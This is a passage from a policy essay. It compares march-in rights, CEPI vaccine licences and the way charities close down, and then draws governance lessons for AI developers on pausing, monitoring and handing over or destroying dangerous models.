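| Time to cure | Fixed, but not public | Fixed, but not public | No fixed cure period among the four conditions |
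| What passes | Money | Licence, materials, data and help | Licence to the patent |
| Who receives it | The foundation | Manufacturers approved in advance | A responsible applicant |
| During a dispute | Not specified in the clause | CEPI may act if there is an outbreak | Often suspended until appeals end |

### Whether an unused clause deters anyone

No agency has used its march-in power in 45 years. Several of those GAO interviewed still consider the power valuable because it gives agencies leverage to get inventions onto the market. On that view, companies behave well enough to avoid triggering it. A sceptic would answer that companies no longer worry about a threat that nobody carries out. The lack of use fits both explanations equally well, so the outcomes of past complaints are more informative.

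The record on prices supports the sceptic. Officials refused every petition to use march-in rights to control prices, and said publicly more than once that the power was unsuitable for this. IPWatchdog's *It's Time for NIH to Uphold the Law Once Again*, written by an opponent of this use, quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as rejecting it in 2004 as "not an appropriate means of controlling prices". A company can take such statements into account when it sets a price.

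Suppose a high price earns a company an extra $100 million, and a forced licence would cost it $500 million. The threat of a licence deters the company only if it thinks the chance of the government acting is above 20%. After twelve refusals in twelve requests, a common rule of thumb puts the chance that the next request succeeds at 1 in 14, or about 7%. The expected loss is then about $36 million, which is less than the $100 million gain, so the company keeps its price.

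The refusals are much weaker evidence about companies that leave an invention unused, the problem the Act was mainly meant to prevent, because most petitions were about price. Fewer were about unused inventions, perhaps because the threat kept companies working on their inventions or because outsiders don't notice an abandoned patent.

Universities do use a more modest power, which is to terminate a licence. Their licences typically set dated milestones for research and sales. One university official told GAO that the university rarely has to remind a company of these, but that it terminates the licence if the company misses them and can then offer the invention to another. The milestones are easy to check, the consequence is limited, and the university stands to gain from acting. A federal agency that used its march-in rights over a price would face years of litigation, because no law defines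 what price is unreasonable.

The evidence on medical charities is harder to interpret, because a funder can send a notice to a company without telling the public. The published agreements don't show whether CEPI has exercised its licence, and it may have done so without announcing it. Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* found that CEPI appeared to have kept such a licence in its Covid vaccine agreements with CureVac and Novavax, but that secrecy left the exact conditions unclear. It also said that Moderna, which CEPI had funded too, appeared to be violating CEPI's principle that vaccines should go where public health most needs them. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies, 'global access agreements' fail* also criticised the foundation's contracts during the pandemic.

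A funder's leverage over a company probably depends on how much the company still needs that funder. Moderna had far larger backers, including the US government. A charity that supplied a small part of the money early on can hold strong contractual rights and still hesitate to enforce them against a company whose vaccine is in demand worldwide.

Someone also has to check whether the company is keeping its promises. A review of CEPI's Covid agreements (CEPI, 2022) recommended appointing an "Open Access Officer" and making a named person responsible for raising access in regular meetings with companies. Both measures are inexpensive, and without them a funder might discover a breach only when it needed the vaccine.

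### From a licence to a working product

A licence lets a manufacturer copy a product without being sued, but the manufacturer still has to know how to make it. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing know-how. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company, used public information to produce their first laboratory-scale copy of the vaccine in early 2022. They still had to develop a process that could make enough doses for a population and satisfy regulators.

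Some later licences therefore cover physical materials as well. The Medicines Patent Pool's *NIH Patent License Agreement* (2022) combines patents with biological materials from US government laboratories, and the Pool's *Patent and Material Licence Agreement* (2023) covers both patents and materials for a Spanish vaccine. A ready-made cell line or virus sample can save a manufacturer months of work and removes one source of unexplained differences between the copy and the original.

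Materials and instructions soon go out of date if the developer keeps improving its process. CEPI therefore required CureVac to update them each time it requested a payment, subject to the detailed work plans. Since payment requests were due every six months, the materials should never have been much more than six months old, and CEPI could withhold the next payment if they were. After the last payment, CureVac no longer had this incentive. It still had to update the materials when a trigger occurred or the agreement ended, but by then it might have been in financial trouble or in dispute with CEPI.

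Training a successor early protects against this. CEPI could ask CureVac to help a second manufacturer set up a "warm base", a site that is ready to produce before any outbreak. While CureVac's engineers were still available to answer questions, the site's staff would find out which steps the written instructions had left out. This is expensive because somebody has to pay for a factory that may never be needed.

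Staff continuity is the hardest part of a hand-over to put in a contract. CureVac had to make reasonable efforts to connect its suppliers with the successor, but the agreement does not provide for moving its own engineers, and an employer could hardly promise that they would go. A funder could instead pay key people a bonus for staying through a hand-over. The funder would have to set the money aside in advance, since a failing company could not be relied on to pay.

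### Where a charity's assets go when it closes

A charity that closes must pass on its assets, whatever the reason for closing. To qualify for charitable status under US federal tax law, an organisation must permanently dedicate its assets to charitable purposes. Its founding document therefore usually contains a *dissolution clause*, which requires that anything left after paying debts go to another charity or to a government for public use. If the document names no suitable recipient, a court can choose one. Directors and founders cannot divide the remaining assets among themselves, so they have no financial reason to close a charity that is doing well.

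The clause specifies where the assets go but not when the charity should close. It would require the OpenAI Foundation to keep its shares in the company in charitable use, but it would not protect the models, which belong to the company. When a public benefit corporation closes, its shareholders normally receive what is left after creditors are paid, and a buyer could acquire the models along with the computers.

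Directors of a nonprofit are legally expected to preserve its charitable assets, and deleting a dangerous model worth billions of dollars might look like a failure to do so. An AI nonprofit's founding document should therefore explicitly allow the directors to destroy technology when passing it on would defeat the mission.

### Closing a programme because the evidence changed

Charities rarely close a programme because it does not work, but Evidence Action, an American charity, closed No Lean Season in 2019. The programme lent poor families in rural Bangladesh bus fare so that someone could find work elsewhere in the hungry months before the harvest. In a 2008 experiment, a small payment had led 22% of households to send a migrant, and those families ate noticeably better.

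Evidence Action expanded the programme and arranged another randomised trial at the larger scale. In November 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, added No Lean Season to its list of top charities. The trial covered that autumn's lean season and found no sign that the loans had increased migration or income. Evidence Action announced the result a year later, stopped seeking new money for the programme and agreed with GiveWell to remove it from the list. It tried a revised version in the 2018 season and announced in June 2019 that it was closing the programme, about a year and a half after the 2017 season ended.

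The charity's own leaders made the decision, and no funder or regulator forced them to. They had arranged in advance to collect the evidence, and without the trial they could have kept quoting the 2008 result. But they do not appear to have published a threshold for closing beforehand. In the terms used for AI developers, the trigger was discretionary, and it worked because the leaders wanted to know the trial's result.

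Evidence Action also had other programmes, so closing this one did not threaten the organisation or most of its staff's jobs. A company with a single product would find the same decision much harder. Mushfiq Mobarak, one of the economists behind the original experiment, and his colleagues later concluded that loan officers had favoured people who were likely to migrate anyway, so the fault may have been in the delivery rather than the idea. The extra season gave Evidence Action some protection against closing too quickly, and an ineffective loan did little harm in the meantime. An AI developer with a dangerous model could not responsibly keep it in use for another season to make sure.

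Ending a programme can also harm the people who already depend on it. If CEPI's agreement with CureVac ends during a clinical trial, CureVac may not enrol anyone else. The committees overseeing the trial must plan an orderly end with regard for the patients' safety and rights, and consult the relevant ethics committee.

### Closing on a fixed date

Some foundations avoid arguments about evidence by setting a closing date. Atlantic Philanthropies, which the businessman Chuck Feeney founded in 1982, decided in 2002 to spend everything it had. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. The Gates Foundation announced in May 2025 that it would close at the end of 2045. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years* (2025) explains that the long notice is also meant to give time to plan to the institutions that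 will outlast the foundation.

Everyone can tell whether a closing date has arrived, and staff and grantees can prepare for it. Atlantic had four years between its last grants and its closure to finish its remaining work. But the date doesn't depend on whether the work is done. Malaria may still be killing people in 2046, and the Gates Foundation would have to rely on others to continue the work. The date is not entirely binding either. The foundation had previously planned to close 20 years after its founders' deaths, and the people who brought that date forward could presumably move it again.

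A closing date suits an organisation whose main task is to spend money, because it can plan its spending around that date. A fixed date such as 2035 would make little sense for an AI developer, because it would not depend on what the developer's models could do by then. A six-month limit on permission to run a dangerous model, renewable only by an independent body, could be more useful. Without renewal, the model would stop by default, and nobody would have to prove a new danger.

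### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could grant rights in advance, as CureVac did, and let them take effect while a dispute continues. But those rights should only allow a pause or an inspection. CEPI can act quickly because a mistake would probably lead to some unnecessary vaccine production, and money can compensate CureVac for that. A developer that handed over its model and then won the dispute could not reliably get it back.

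Vaccines are easier to withdraw than model weights. Under CEPI's agreement with CureVac, if safety problems threaten the vaccine's future and CEPI ends the contract, CureVac must immediately stop production and recall the product. A manufacturer can trace vaccine batches by number, and any doses it misses eventually expire. Model weights can be copied without removing the original, and the copies never expire. A recipient can certify that it has deleted its copies, but nobody can prove that it kept none.

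An AI developer should not adopt CEPI's list of triggers unchanged. Serious safety problems entitle CEPI to bring in other manufacturers, who might fix a faulty process. But if an AI model is dangerous because of what it can do, giving it to more organisations creates more places from which somebody could steal or misuse it. CEPI's licence is also non-exclusive because several suppliers are better than one in an epidemic, whereas a dangerous model should have as few holders as possible.

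The know-how problem is also partly reversed for AI. A vaccine recipe without trained staff produces nothing for months, whereas a competent recipient with enough computers could run a copied model almost at once, but might lack the monitoring software, the records of earlier failures and the engineers who understand them. A developer could therefore deposit its safety tools and test records, but not the weights, with a chosen successor every six months. Investors could tie payments to these deposits, as CEPI tied its updates to grants. The successor's staff could practise running the monitors on a harmless model, much as a warm base prepares a factory.

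CureVac's treatment of its sequence-optimising method is a better precedent for the model itself, because CEPI could ask for results without holding the tool. A developer could likewise let a successor or safety institute use a model on computers the developer controls, and cut off access if something went wrong. The arrangement fails if the developer closes, because somebody must then take over the computers or delete the weights.

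That work needs money and staff, and a closing company is likely to be short of both. If security and monitoring cost $3 million a month and an orderly closure took 18 months, a laboratory would need $54 million that its creditors could not reach. It would have to set the money aside while it was still financially healthy, and decide then whether the weights should go to a named recipient or be destroyed before the last security engineer left.
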